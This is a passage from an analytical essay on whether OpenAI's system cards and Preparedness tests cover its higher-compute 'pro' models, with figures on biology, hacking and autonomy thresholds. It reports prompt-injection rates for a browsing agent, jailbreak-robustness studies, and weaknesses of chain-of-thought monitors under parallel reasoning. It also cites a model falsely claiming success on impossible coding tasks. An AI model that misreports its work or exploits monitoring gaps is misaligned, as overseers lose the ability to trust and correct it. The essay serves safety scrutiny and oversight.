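| Cybersecurity | Low | Release still allowed | 13% of professional hacking challenges solved in 12 attempts |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | No release without safeguards that lowered the rating | Below the expert average on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting |
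| Persuasion | Medium | No release without safeguards that lowered the rating | More persuasive than roughly 80–90% of human arguments |
| Model autonomy | Low | Release still allowed | 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified; none of the main agent tasks properly completed |

These margins are hard to measure because the card contains no score thresholds between ratings, so the ratings depended on the committee's judgement.

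In cybersecurity and autonomy, o1 was rated two levels below the one that would have prevented its release. Even if a large underestimate of o1-pro's capabilities in these areas had left it with too low a rating, the correct rating could still have allowed OpenAI to sell it.

The margin was smaller in biology, where o1 scored 33–34% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with an expert average of 38.4%. If pro mode had raised that score by eight points, as it did in mathematics, it would have exceeded the expert average. On multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, o1 had already beaten the median expert score of 57%, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

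OpenAI stopped at a Medium rating mainly because non-experts would still need hands-on laboratory skills, which longer reasoning does not directly supply. Beating experts on a written test would not by itself have meant a High rating. OpenAI also had outside specialists try to design new chemical and biological weapons with a version of o1 that lacked safety training. The specialists rated 22 of their 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High.

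Persuasion was also one level from the limit, but there is less reason to think more compute would have mattered. When people compared short political messages, they preferred those from o1 without safety training to those from GPT-4o only 47.1% of the time. GPT-4o does not reason at length before it answers, so reasoning seems to have helped little on this task.

### From the tested checkpoint to o1-pro

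To apply these ratings to o1-pro, a reader has to assume that the near-final checkpoint was a good proxy for the released o1, and that the released o1 was a good proxy for o1-pro. OpenAI defended the first assumption in the section it added to the card, but published no argument for the second. If both assumptions fail, the errors probably add up rather than cancel, because the released o1 was better than the checkpoint and pro mode was better than o1.

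Some of the tests already used a lot of compute, which makes o1 a better proxy for o1-pro. For the multiple-choice questions on virology, practical laboratory knowledge and nuclear weapons, OpenAI took the majority answer from 32 attempts. A pro tier that voted over fewer attempts would have added little. The hacking tests gave the model 12 attempts, so their results similarly cover a tier that selects among 12 or fewer.

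OpenAI scored other tests, including SWE-bench Verified and BioLP-Bench (the other laboratory troubleshooting test), on the average single attempt. It wrote in its discussion of SWE-bench that "inference-time compute techniques" were among the things likely to improve o1's performance further. It also described all its Preparedness results as a lower bound, partly because longer runs might reveal more. Mowshowitz replied that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound.

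METR's results are the closest thing in the card to a test of o1 with more compute. With simple supporting software, the o1 checkpoint METR tested seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model on METR's tasks. METR then had the system choose among six options at each step, and the score rose to about the level of people given two hours per task. METR also made other changes to the software, so the extra options may account for only part of the gain. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, such as failures to use the tools correctly.

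Those failures suggest how the two gaps could compound. Suppose a checkpoint solves a task 10% of the time, and better instruction-following raises this to 15% in the released model. A system that makes six independent attempts and always recognises a success would solve the task 47% of the time with the checkpoint and 62% with the released model. The difference between the models grows from five percentage points to fifteen, and someone who had seen only the checkpoint's single-attempt score would have expected a 10% success rate.

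These numbers are invented, and o1-pro may not have worked this way. OpenAI could have replaced both assumptions with a measurement by running the hacking and laboratory tests on o1-pro. It had three and a half months between the ChatGPT launch and the API release. If it ran them, it did not add the results to the o1 card.

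## o3-pro and the claim that it is the same model as o3

OpenAI released o3-pro on 10 June 2025, eight weeks after o3. It replaced o1-pro for ChatGPT Pro and Team subscribers, and developers could use it through the API the same day. OpenAI addressed safety in one sentence of the announcement in its *Model Release Notes*, writing that o3-pro "uses the same underlying model as o3" and that "full safety details can be found in the o3 system card".

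This was more than OpenAI had published about o1-pro, because it gave a reason. The claim that o3-pro and o3 are the same underlying model is plausible, but it does not by itself make the o3 card a full account of o3-pro's safety. That also depends on whether OpenAI's tests of o3 covered what the model could do with much more compute.

### The advertised gains

OpenAI's launch charts compared o3-pro with o1-pro and with o3 at medium reasoning effort. Johnivan (2025) gives the figures in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its ‘Most Intelligent Model’*.

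| Test | Scoring | o1-pro | o3 (medium) | o3-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | One attempt | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| AIME 2024 | Four out of four | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | One attempt | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| GPQA Diamond | Four out of four | 74% | 67% | 76% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | One attempt | 1707 | 2517 | 2748 |
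| Codeforces | Four out of four | 1423 | 2011 | 2301 |

On a single attempt, o3-pro beat o3 by 3 points in both mathematics and science. On the "4/4 reliability" test, it beat o3 by 10 points in mathematics and 9 in science.

The reliability test magnifies small differences in accuracy. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will get the question right four times in a row about 66% of the time (0.9^4). Raising its accuracy to 95% raises that figure to 81%.

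o3's actual results were better than this formula predicts, because it answered many questions correctly every time and made most of its errors on the rest. In science, its score fell by 14 points between the single-attempt test and the reliability test. Those 14 points came from questions that it answered correctly one, two or three times out of four. Each such question adds at most three-quarters of a mark to the single-attempt score, so there must have been enough of them to make up at least 19% of the test. For o3-pro the fall was 8 points and the minimum is 11%. (This assumes that OpenAI calculated both scores from the same four attempts.) The extra compute seems to have worked partly by turning occasional successes into regular ones.

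Greater consistency could matter for misuse even when the average score hardly changes. If advice is right 90% of the time at each step of a ten-step procedure, someone following it would get all ten steps right 35% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. Novices would benefit the most because they are less able to spot a bad step.

Outside tests found more uneven gains. The research group Epoch AI scores o3-pro at 147 on its general capability index, the same as an OpenAI model dated 16 April 2025, presumably o3. On the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles, Epoch lists 59% for o3-pro and 61% for the April model. Reasoning effort made more difference on these puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium.

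Mowshowitz collected further results in *o3 turns pro* (2025). On a word-puzzle benchmark, o3-pro scored 87.3% and o3 scored 79.5%. But o3-pro's overall score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, was no higher than o3's, mainly because it did far worse at agentic coding. Bindu Reddy, who announced the LiveBench result, blamed poor tool use. Many hacking tests also require a model to use tools over many steps, so o3-pro could plausibly have scored below o3 on some of them.

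### The case for relying on the o3 card

OpenAI did not explain the reasoning behind its sentence, but there is a good argument for it. Once a model is on sale, its developer has little control over the software that customers build around it. A customer can write a program that sends o3 the same question twenty times and uses another model to pick the best answer. The tests that justified releasing o3 should therefore already have allowed for such software. On this view, o3-pro is another such program, written by OpenAI. If running o3 many times makes it dangerous, the mistake was releasing o3 in April.

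Prices support this argument. o3-pro cost ten times as much per token as o3, so a customer could buy about ten o3 answers for the price of one o3-pro answer of the same length. Mowshowitz quoted a user who thought 20 o3 prompts were better than o3-pro for everything except some very advanced and specific problems.

*OpenAI debuts o3-pro, an updated reasoning model* reports that OpenAI also cut the price of o3 by 80% on the day it released o3-pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could then afford five times as many attempts with o3. Testing the model once, with a budget large enough to cover later price cuts and heavier settings, makes more sense than requiring a new system card for every price cut.

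The comparison with customers' own software has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from customers, so their programs can compare only finished answers and whatever reasoning summaries the model provides, while OpenAI's own system could compare the full reasoning. Second, the High threshold in biology concerns novices, who may not know how to build a program that runs and compares many attempts but could use o3-pro as a finished product in a chat window.

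Neither weakness would matter if OpenAI had tested o3 with enough compute and good enough supporting software. The argument therefore depends on the testing described in the o3 card.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI adopted the day before it published the o3 card, sets a demanding standard for such tests. OpenAI intends to use the highest system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds", meaning the software that runs a model and connects it to tools. OpenAI also says testers should account for the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights it plans to release.

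A card that met this standard in full would largely cover o3-pro. But the clause applies to the model OpenAI is about to deploy, and in April that was o3 without a pro tier. OpenAI could have satisfied the clause by testing o3 at high reasoning effort, the top setting customers were about to get, without learning how o3-pro, released in June, would perform. It had some reason to expect that a heavier setting might follow, since it was already selling o1-pro.

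Whether o3-pro needed its own assessment depends on a different clause, which sets the framework's scope. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's written assessment of the protections around a model) already addresses the risks. o3 had not reached High, so it had not triggered a Safeguards Report. The answer therefore depends on whether o3-pro had a plausible chance of reaching High.

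The clause on changes to an existing model is less clear, because OpenAI does not define when an earlier report is "no longer reasonably applicable". A natural reading is that a report stops applying when repeating its tests on the new product could lead to a different decision. A large increase in compute might change the decision for a model just below a threshold but not for one far below it.

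OpenAI could reply that its "below High" rating for o3 already allowed for some improvement. Because it regards test results as a lower bound, it commits in the framework to incorporating that uncertainty into its assessments, so the rating could include a safety margin large enough for o3-pro. However, OpenAI did not publish the size of any such margin for o3.

The duty to publish is narrower than the duty to test. OpenAI promises to release information about its results, including the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying, only for "major deployments", and it does not define "major". It could have tested o3-pro internally, decided that the release was not major and published nothing, without clearly breaking its policy. OpenAI did not say in the o3-pro announcement whether the Safety Advisory Group, which decides doubtful cases, had considered the question.

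### How OpenAI tested o3

OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April. OpenAI had tried to draw out more capability with methods including different prompts and supporting software, and a "helpful-only" version trained to answer even unsafe requests. The number of attempts varied from test to test.

| Test | How OpenAI scored it | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
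| Professional hacking challenges | At least one success in 12 attempts | 59% |
| Simulated network attacks, unaided or with hints | At least one success in 12 attempts | Not solved |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | Average of 4 single attempts | 71% (helpful-only version) |
| Replicating code changes by OpenAI staff | Number of attempts not stated | 44% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software work) | One attempt, high effort | Well below the full possible payout |
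| PaperBench (replicating AI research papers) | One attempt, high effort | 18% |
| Biology tests | No number of attempts in the written description | Mixed results against expert baselines |

The card's hacking tests come closest to covering o3-pro. As with o1, the model got 12 attempts, so the results cover a system that selects among 12 or fewer attempts, but not one that lets each attempt run longer. OpenAI attributed o3's improvement over earlier models partly to its ability to make use of long runs, so longer runs might have raised the score further.

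The simulated attacks provide better evidence that o3 was far from High in this area. In the harder of two scenarios, the model had to break into a small online retailer's network and steal data from its cloud storage. OpenAI ran 30 trials with no help and 30 with a rough plan, and o3 failed them all. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail 30 times in a row 21% of the time, so the failures alone do not prove that success was impossible. But OpenAI also tracked intermediate steps. Without help, its models did not get very far, and with the rough plan, they got stuck when they had to run their own code on the web server, so more attempts would probably not have been enough.

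Pattern Labs, an outside security company, similarly concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. o3 solved 16 of the company's 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

The tests for AI self-improvement mostly used single attempts, so they are weaker evidence about a pro tier. But o3 looks well short of the High threshold here too. On PaperBench, it did worse than o1, which scored 23%, and neither came close to replicating research papers reliably. A few more points would not have brought o3 up to the standard of a strong mid-career engineer, which High requires.

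Readers most need the number of attempts for the biology tests, but the text of the card does not give it. OpenAI may have taken the majority answer from 32 attempts on some multiple-choice tests, as it did for o1, but it didn't say so there.

OpenAI also warned in the card that longer runs "could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed in our tests". In the section on safeguards, it attributed its reasoning models' capability gains to their ability to reason and use test-time compute. Both passages are hard to reconcile with treating the o3 results as a full account of o3-pro, whose selling point is more test-time compute.

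### How near o3 was to High in biology

o3 was below High in all three areas, so a higher score for o3-pro could in principle have moved it into High and triggered the required safeguards.

Biology was the area where this was most likely. OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which is its definition of High. It expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The card describes four tests:

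| Test | Baseline | Result for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | No expert baseline given | Above 20% at every stage (helpful-only version) |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions with images | Average human score of 40% | Above the baseline, as was the older GPT-4o |
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Only the helpful-only version with web browsing beat the median; none reached the consensus |
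| Multiple-choice questions on practical and little-known laboratory knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two baselines |

The strongest version of o3 was therefore less than 12 points below the expert consensus on laboratory protocols, and o3 was less than 17 points below it on practical knowledge. A gain the size of o3-pro's 3 points on science questions would probably not have closed either gap, though gains can differ a lot from test to test. Web browsing alone had added 7 points to the released version's practical knowledge score.

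Beating a human baseline would not automatically have put o3-pro at High, since even GPT-4o had passed the virology baseline. A strong result would more likely have led the Safety Advisory Group to ask for deeper testing than to change the rating immediately. o3-pro probably belonged below High. But o3 was so close to the High threshold that more compute could at least plausibly have taken o3-pro over it, and the framework requires an assessment when that is plausible.

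Checking would have been cheap. The virology and protocol tests together contain 458 questions. Assuming 20,000 output tokens per answer at o3-pro's public price, running both tests once would have cost about $730, and running them twelve times about $8,800. Staff time would have added to the cost, but OpenAI already had the questions and grading methods.

OpenAI had some protection in case the rating was wrong. Before releasing o3, it introduced a monitor that scans conversations for biological and chemical risk and can block replies. In a simulation on 309 conversations that red-teamers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed 4. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. The o3-pro announcement doesn't mention the monitor, though OpenAI may well have used it for o3-pro too.

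### Objections from Brundage and Mowshowitz

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024, objected to the missing system card soon after the release. In posts that Mowshowitz quoted in *o3 turns pro*, Brundage argued that people use the term "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare for, it should have said so.

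He was not very worried about o3-pro itself and suspected that it belonged at the same Preparedness level as o3. He was concerned that more capable models would follow, and that "lax processes/corner-cutting/groupthink" would become more dangerous over time.

Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI could do without a separate card if it explained why. He suggested three explanations it might have given:

- **OpenAI had already tested o3 with heavy inference compute.** The card supports this reasonably well for hacking, but its description of the biology tests does not establish it.
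- **OpenAI had tested o3-pro and found no important difference.** Mowshowitz guessed that this was roughly the situation. OpenAI did not confirm it in its announcement.
- **Only subscribers paying $200 a month could use o3-pro, so it didn't count as a release.** Mowshowitz considered this unacceptable, though consistent with OpenAI's past decisions. It would also have been untrue, because OpenAI offered o3-pro to Team subscribers and API customers on the first day.

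He went further than Brundage by asking to see o3-pro's test results on the same charts as o3's. He argued that the framework relies on published test results and that o3-pro's were presumably different from o3's. The policy doesn't clearly support a demand this strong, but Brundage's is hard to dispute, and one sentence stating whether anyone had tested o3-pro would have met it.

Mowshowitz recorded no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI has since revised the web version of the o3 card at least twice. In July 2025 it replaced the single-run SWE-Lancer results with an average of three runs. In April 2026 it added tests of whether a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour by reading o3's chain of thought. Neither revision included results for o3-pro.

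### The o3 Operator addendum

Less than three weeks before it released o3-pro, OpenAI had handled another product based on o3 differently. Operator is an agent that uses a web browser for a customer by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. On 23 May 2025, OpenAI moved it from GPT-4o to a version of o3 and published a five-page addendum to the o3 card (OpenAI, 2025).

Unlike o3-pro, this version of Operator had further fine-tuning, mainly to teach it when to refuse a request and when to ask the user for confirmation, so OpenAI had good reason to repeat its behaviour tests. On a standard set of jailbreaks, Operator avoided unsafe output 97% of the time, the same as o3. It scored 92% on personal data, one of 13 categories of forbidden content, compared with 100% for o3. OpenAI also tested risks specific to a browsing agent, such as instructions hidden in a web page. Hidden instructions affected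 the new version 20% of the time and the old one 23%.

None of this was as necessary for o3-pro, whose refusals probably carried over from o3.

OpenAI did not report a full new set of Preparedness tests for Operator's dangerous capabilities either, and wrote that Operator "inherits" o3's ratings. But it defended this in a paragraph, pointing out that the model had little additional training and no direct access to a coding environment or a command line. It also ran its biology tests and confirmed that Operator did worse than o3.

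That reasoning works because Operator was weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already assessed. If o3 was below High, a weaker variant was too. The reasoning fails for o3-pro, which OpenAI was advertising as better than o3 at science. A similar paragraph with a biology result for o3-pro would have answered most of the criticism.

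## GPT-5 Pro: base results as proxies, with biology tested again

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two months after o3-pro, and this time discussed the pro tier in the system card itself. It did not rerun the behavioral tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies" for how the pro tier would perform. It did test the pro setting separately for biology.

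OpenAI's only stated reason for relying on proxies was that pro is gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, and it had said much the same about o3-pro. This time it also admitted skipping some tests, which is close to what Brundage had asked for in June. The statement opens the part of the card on refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection, factual errors and deception, so OpenAI probably did not mean it to cover dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not support the statement with even a small comparison, such as running one set of jailbreaks with and without parallel compute.

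OpenAI tested biology again because parallel compute can raise some scores and because gpt-5-thinking was near the High threshold. This reasoning implies that a pro tier needs its own tests when its base model is close enough to a threshold that extra compute might push it over. By that rule, OpenAI should also have tested o3-pro, since it had rated o3 below High but "on the cusp" in biology. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a criticism of a later pro release, cites the GPT-5 decision as a precedent. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* card, the exception to using base results as proxies is no longer limited to biology.

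OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry at both settings, and its safeguards covered all pro traffic. The separate tests of pro were therefore unlikely to change much. A strong result could have turned the precautionary rating into a firm one, but the same safeguards would have applied unless the result suggested Critical capability.

### The biology results

OpenAI published the biology scores as charts. Its commentary never singles out the pro setting, but it names the top scorer on three of the five tests and compares the models with human experts. If "all models" in that commentary includes gpt-5-thinking-pro, its scores must fall within these limits:

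| Test | Size | Expert baseline | Limits on the pro setting's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat | Not stated | None given | None |
| Virology troubleshooting with images | 350 questions | Median 22.1% | Above the median |
| Open-ended questions on faulty published protocols | 108 questions | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below the median |
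| Multiple-choice questions on practical and little-known laboratory knowledge | Not stated | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between the two baselines, and no higher than o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 questions | 80th percentile 36.4% | No higher than gpt-5-thinking, which beat o3 by one point |

The virology baseline is lower than the 40% in the o3 card because questions can now have several correct answers, which makes them harder for both people and models.

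The pro setting did not beat the base model on TroubleshootingBench, and neither setting beat o3, an older model, on practical knowledge. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, Mowshowitz (2025) read the charts as showing little change from earlier models on any of the five tests.

One likely explanation is that these tests depend heavily on knowledge. OpenAI wrote some of the practical questions so that only people who had tried the procedure would know the answer. A model that lacks the fact won't gain it through more attempts, and if it has a common misconception, a vote among its answers will reinforce it. Poor selection could also be to blame, since the open-ended protocol questions give a selector nothing to check an answer against. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same selection problem for agents.

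The tests are also too small to detect a modest gain, so the result is better evidence against a large improvement than a small one. With 156 questions and a score near 36%, a single run has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7.5 percentage points. o3-pro had gained 3 points over o3 in science, and these tests could easily miss a true improvement of that size.

SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested gpt-5-thinking but not the pro setting. On its main virology test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4%, o3 42.0% and human experts 22.6%. SecureBio also found that performance on a long plasmid-design task varied strongly with how the model was configured, so two settings may score differently.

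More compute is also only one way to draw out a capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, complained that OpenAI had fine-tuned its weaker open-weight model to maximize its biology capabilities but had not done the same with GPT-5. OpenAI had a fair reason to treat the two differently, because anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, but testing pro still did not establish the most that GPT-5 could do.

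### Hacking and self-improvement

OpenAI reported no results for hacking or self-improvement in the pro setting. It did not explain why, but its reason for retesting biology suggests that it left them out because the model was not near the High threshold in either area.

The evidence for this is good in hacking, where a pro tier would have needed far more than a few extra points to reach High. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-5-thinking failed all 30 unaided trials on each of five simulated networks, four of them fairly easy. Given a rough plan, it occasionally solved two of the easy ones. Pattern Labs found that it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and again concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

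But other results in the same tests suggest that the amount of work a system does can change its score. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product that uses a browser and other tools, failed on one of the easy networks in all 16 trials when OpenAI first tested it. With 30 trials, it succeeded once. If its true success rate is 1 in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all of the first 16 trials. At the same rate, a system that made 12 attempts would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

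The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini also beat gpt-5-thinking. It solved an easy network twice without help and was the first model to solve the medium one with hints. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking typically did shorter runs. A pro tier might fix that if it worked for longer, but might not if it made several short attempts.

Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI should run its Preparedness tests only on pro unless time pressure is part of the test. His argument is strong for capability tests, since pro is the most powerful version a customer can buy. But testing only pro goes too far, because the mini model's results show that the highest-compute setting is not always the most capable at a given task, and o3-pro did worse than o3 at agentic coding. It would be safer to test several settings and use the highest score.

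For self-improvement, OpenAI mostly scored single attempts, which do not establish an upper bound on what a pro tier could achieve. One test consists of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. gpt-5-thinking scored highest, at 2%. If it has a 2% chance of solving each problem, making 16 attempts and always selecting the best one would raise the score to 28%. If it instead solves one problem 40% of the time and never solves the rest, which also averages 2%, the same method could not raise the score above 5%.

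METR's evaluation is more reassuring. It estimated that gpt-5-thinking had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage research or survive on its own outside human control. It expected those conclusions to hold after further improvement, provided it was no larger than the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had told METR that it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve the model's performance.

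Whether pro stayed within that allowance is unknown. METR saw signs that a larger token budget might have helped even the base model. But by Mowshowitz's account, METR would not have worried until the 50% figure reached about 40 hours, nearly 18 times its estimate for gpt-5-thinking. AISI later found that with a token limit 20 times higher, the best models could handle hacking tasks about seven times as long. A sevenfold increase here would bring gpt-5-thinking to about 16 hours. Leaving pro out of these tests was therefore unlikely to change a rating, but readers have no measurement of what the extra compute added.

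### Longer reasoning and refusals

Using base results as a proxy for GPT-5 Pro's behaviour would be cautious if extra reasoning only ever made a model safer. OpenAI researchers had tested this idea in January 2025. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini with varying amounts of reasoning. When the rule was clear, such as an instruction to ignore certain text in an arithmetic problem, longer reasoning often pushed the attacks' success rate towards zero. For harmful requests, more reasoning did not reliably stop an automated attacker, which kept finding wordings for which an answer did not clearly break the policy.

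*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in 12 open-weight models. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of instructions hidden in its input that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%, while Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests stayed at about 70%. The paper also warned that a model that uses tools while it reasons can act on a malicious instruction before it writes an answer, so a safe final answer does not guarantee that its earlier actions were safe.

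GPT-5 may benefit more from extra compute than these small models did. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and gpt-5-thinking did well on OpenAI's jailbreak tests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) also found that higher reasoning effort improved refusals when a harmful aim was implied rather than stated, though models still gave some unsafe answers.

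Reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse. Fu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a model's reasoning weakened its safety signals or steered it towards complying with harmful requests.

Together, the studies suggest that reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but its effects are less predictable when the rule leaves room for judgement. The base model's results are probably a cautious proxy for pro on prompt injection and a reasonable one on plainly harmful requests. They are a weaker proxy on borderline requests, where OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a safe, general answer instead of refusing outright. Whether such an answer is safe depends on how much detail it contains, and customers pay for pro partly to get better answers.

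### Choosing among attempts

These experiments mostly lengthened a single line of reasoning, while gpt-5-thinking-pro runs several. The difference matters because models do not refuse consistently. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that one sample from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, agreed with the majority verdict of 20 samples on 92.5% of prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models without any jailbreak. When asked each question once, the same Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

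One pro answer uses fewer than 10,000 attempts, but even a much smaller number could matter if the system tends to select answers that comply. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of complying with a harmful request, and the selector always picks a compliant answer over a refusal. With 16 attempts, the system would comply about 15% of the time (1 − 0.99^16).

This is an upper bound for a system that selects among 16 such attempts, not an estimate for GPT-5 Pro, whose number of attempts is not public. For a rough sense of scale, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* card puts the inference budget of GPT-5.5 Pro, a later pro tier, at about ten times that of GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI's life-sciences model.

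The same calculation applies to two results in the GPT-5 card. In one test, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers to biologists' most difficult prompts 7.9% of the time. In the other, it misrepresented its work on 17% of coding tasks that had an obstacle it could not remove.

| Failure | Single attempt | Worst case with 16 attempts, if every prompt is equally risky | Worst case, if a few prompts always fail and the rest never do |
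|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example of compliance | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Unsafe answers to difficult biology prompts | 7.9% | 73% | 7.9% |
| Misrepresented coding work | 17% | 95% | 17% |

An average from the base model is compatible with any value between the last two columns, and that range leaves out selectors that improve safety. If the selector always picked a refusal when there was one, the system would comply only when all 16 attempts did. A majority vote would also remove nearly all compliance on requests that the model answers 1% of the time, but it would increase compliance on any request that the model answers more than half the time.

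A selector is more likely to favor answers that appear successful than to deliberately pick harmful ones. When a coding task is impossible, the model may report failure in one attempt and falsely claim success in another, and a selector that cannot check the work might choose the false claim. OpenAI therefore had particular reason to check whether the base model's deception results held for GPT-5 Pro.

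Harmful compliance is a smaller worry. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an answer without a refusal can still be incoherent or useless, and a selector looking for quality would tend to discard such an answer. OpenAI also ran a separate monitor on gpt-5-thinking's final output, including pro's. On a deliberately difficult set of biology conversations, the monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous ones. If it caught the same share of the 15% in the invented example, about 2.4% would get through.

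### Monitoring the chain of thought

OpenAI can also look for misbehaviour by having another model read the chain of thought. In April 2026, it added a test of this method to the GPT-5 card, covering 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The monitoring model had to infer safety-relevant facts about gpt-5-thinking's behaviour. It did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final answers, and generally better when the reasoning was longer. gpt-5-thinking was easier to monitor than o3. It was also poor at following instructions about what to put in its chain of thought, which suggests it would struggle to disguise its reasoning on request.

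This favours the proxy if extra compute produces longer reasoning. Even then, long reasoning can mislead. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that models sometimes leave out what influenced them or justify a decision after making it.

Parallel compute creates a different problem because it produces more chains, not necessarily longer ones. If the system merges several attempts into one answer, a monitor that reads only one chain may miss the source of a bad step. Reading every chain makes a false alarm more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless chains and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one chain in about 15% of harmless answers built from 16 attempts. OpenAI's April results are for gpt-5-thinking, so they do not establish how well monitoring works on the pro setting.

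## GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro: outside researchers find no published safety results

OpenAI published separate biology results for GPT-5 Pro in August 2025, but none for GPT-5.2 Pro in December or for GPT-5.4 Pro the following March. Two outside researchers noticed the gap by accident in early 2026.

### An accidental test of GPT-5.2 Pro

While evaluating the safety of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, Parv Mahajan and a colleague meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model they were using to run the tests, picked GPT-5.2 Pro instead. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) reports that the mistake cost about $6,000. The same number of tokens on GPT-5.2 Thinking would have cost $500.

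They noticed a marked gain, but the only score they reported is for Fig-QA, the part of LAB-Bench about scientific figures. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Opus 4.6 with tools. They gave no score for GPT-5.2 Thinking, so the size of the gain is unknown. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) lists six results on image and video tests for Thinking but none for Pro. Its results do suggest that tools matter for this sort of question. On a test about charts from scientific papers, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 82.1% without tools and 88.7% when it could run Python.

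The researchers then looked for safety results to compare with theirs and found none. Their best guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the strongest model on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses for at least two months, until Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, and the two releases were eight weeks apart, slightly less than two months.

### What the two system cards cover

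OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2, names GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking but never GPT-5.2 Pro. It states that "GPT-5.2 models" had no plausible chance of reaching High in cybersecurity or self-improvement. That phrase may include Pro, much as "the full family of o1 models" may have included o1-pro, but all the named results are for Instant and Thinking.

The omission is hard to reconcile with the biology retest of GPT-5 Pro. In December, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models "remain on the cusp" of High capability in biology, so its reason for that retest still applied. OpenAI did not explain why it published no result.

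OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) doesn't mention GPT-5.4 Pro either. On 17 March, twelve days after the launch, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-5.4 mini with its own results in biology, hacking and self-improvement. OpenAI therefore gave a smaller, weaker model its own ratings but not the most expensive one. It had some reason for this, since mini was trained separately and OpenAI needed evidence to rate it below High, as it wanted to. But an attacker would be more interested in Pro. In April OpenAI updated its tests of chain-of-thought monitoring in the web versions of both cards, again without adding anything on Pro.

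### The March 2026 post and its correction

Mahajan and his colleague published their post soon after GPT-5.4 came out. They argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI had released it without public safety evaluations. They supported the first claim with scores that the three developers had published:

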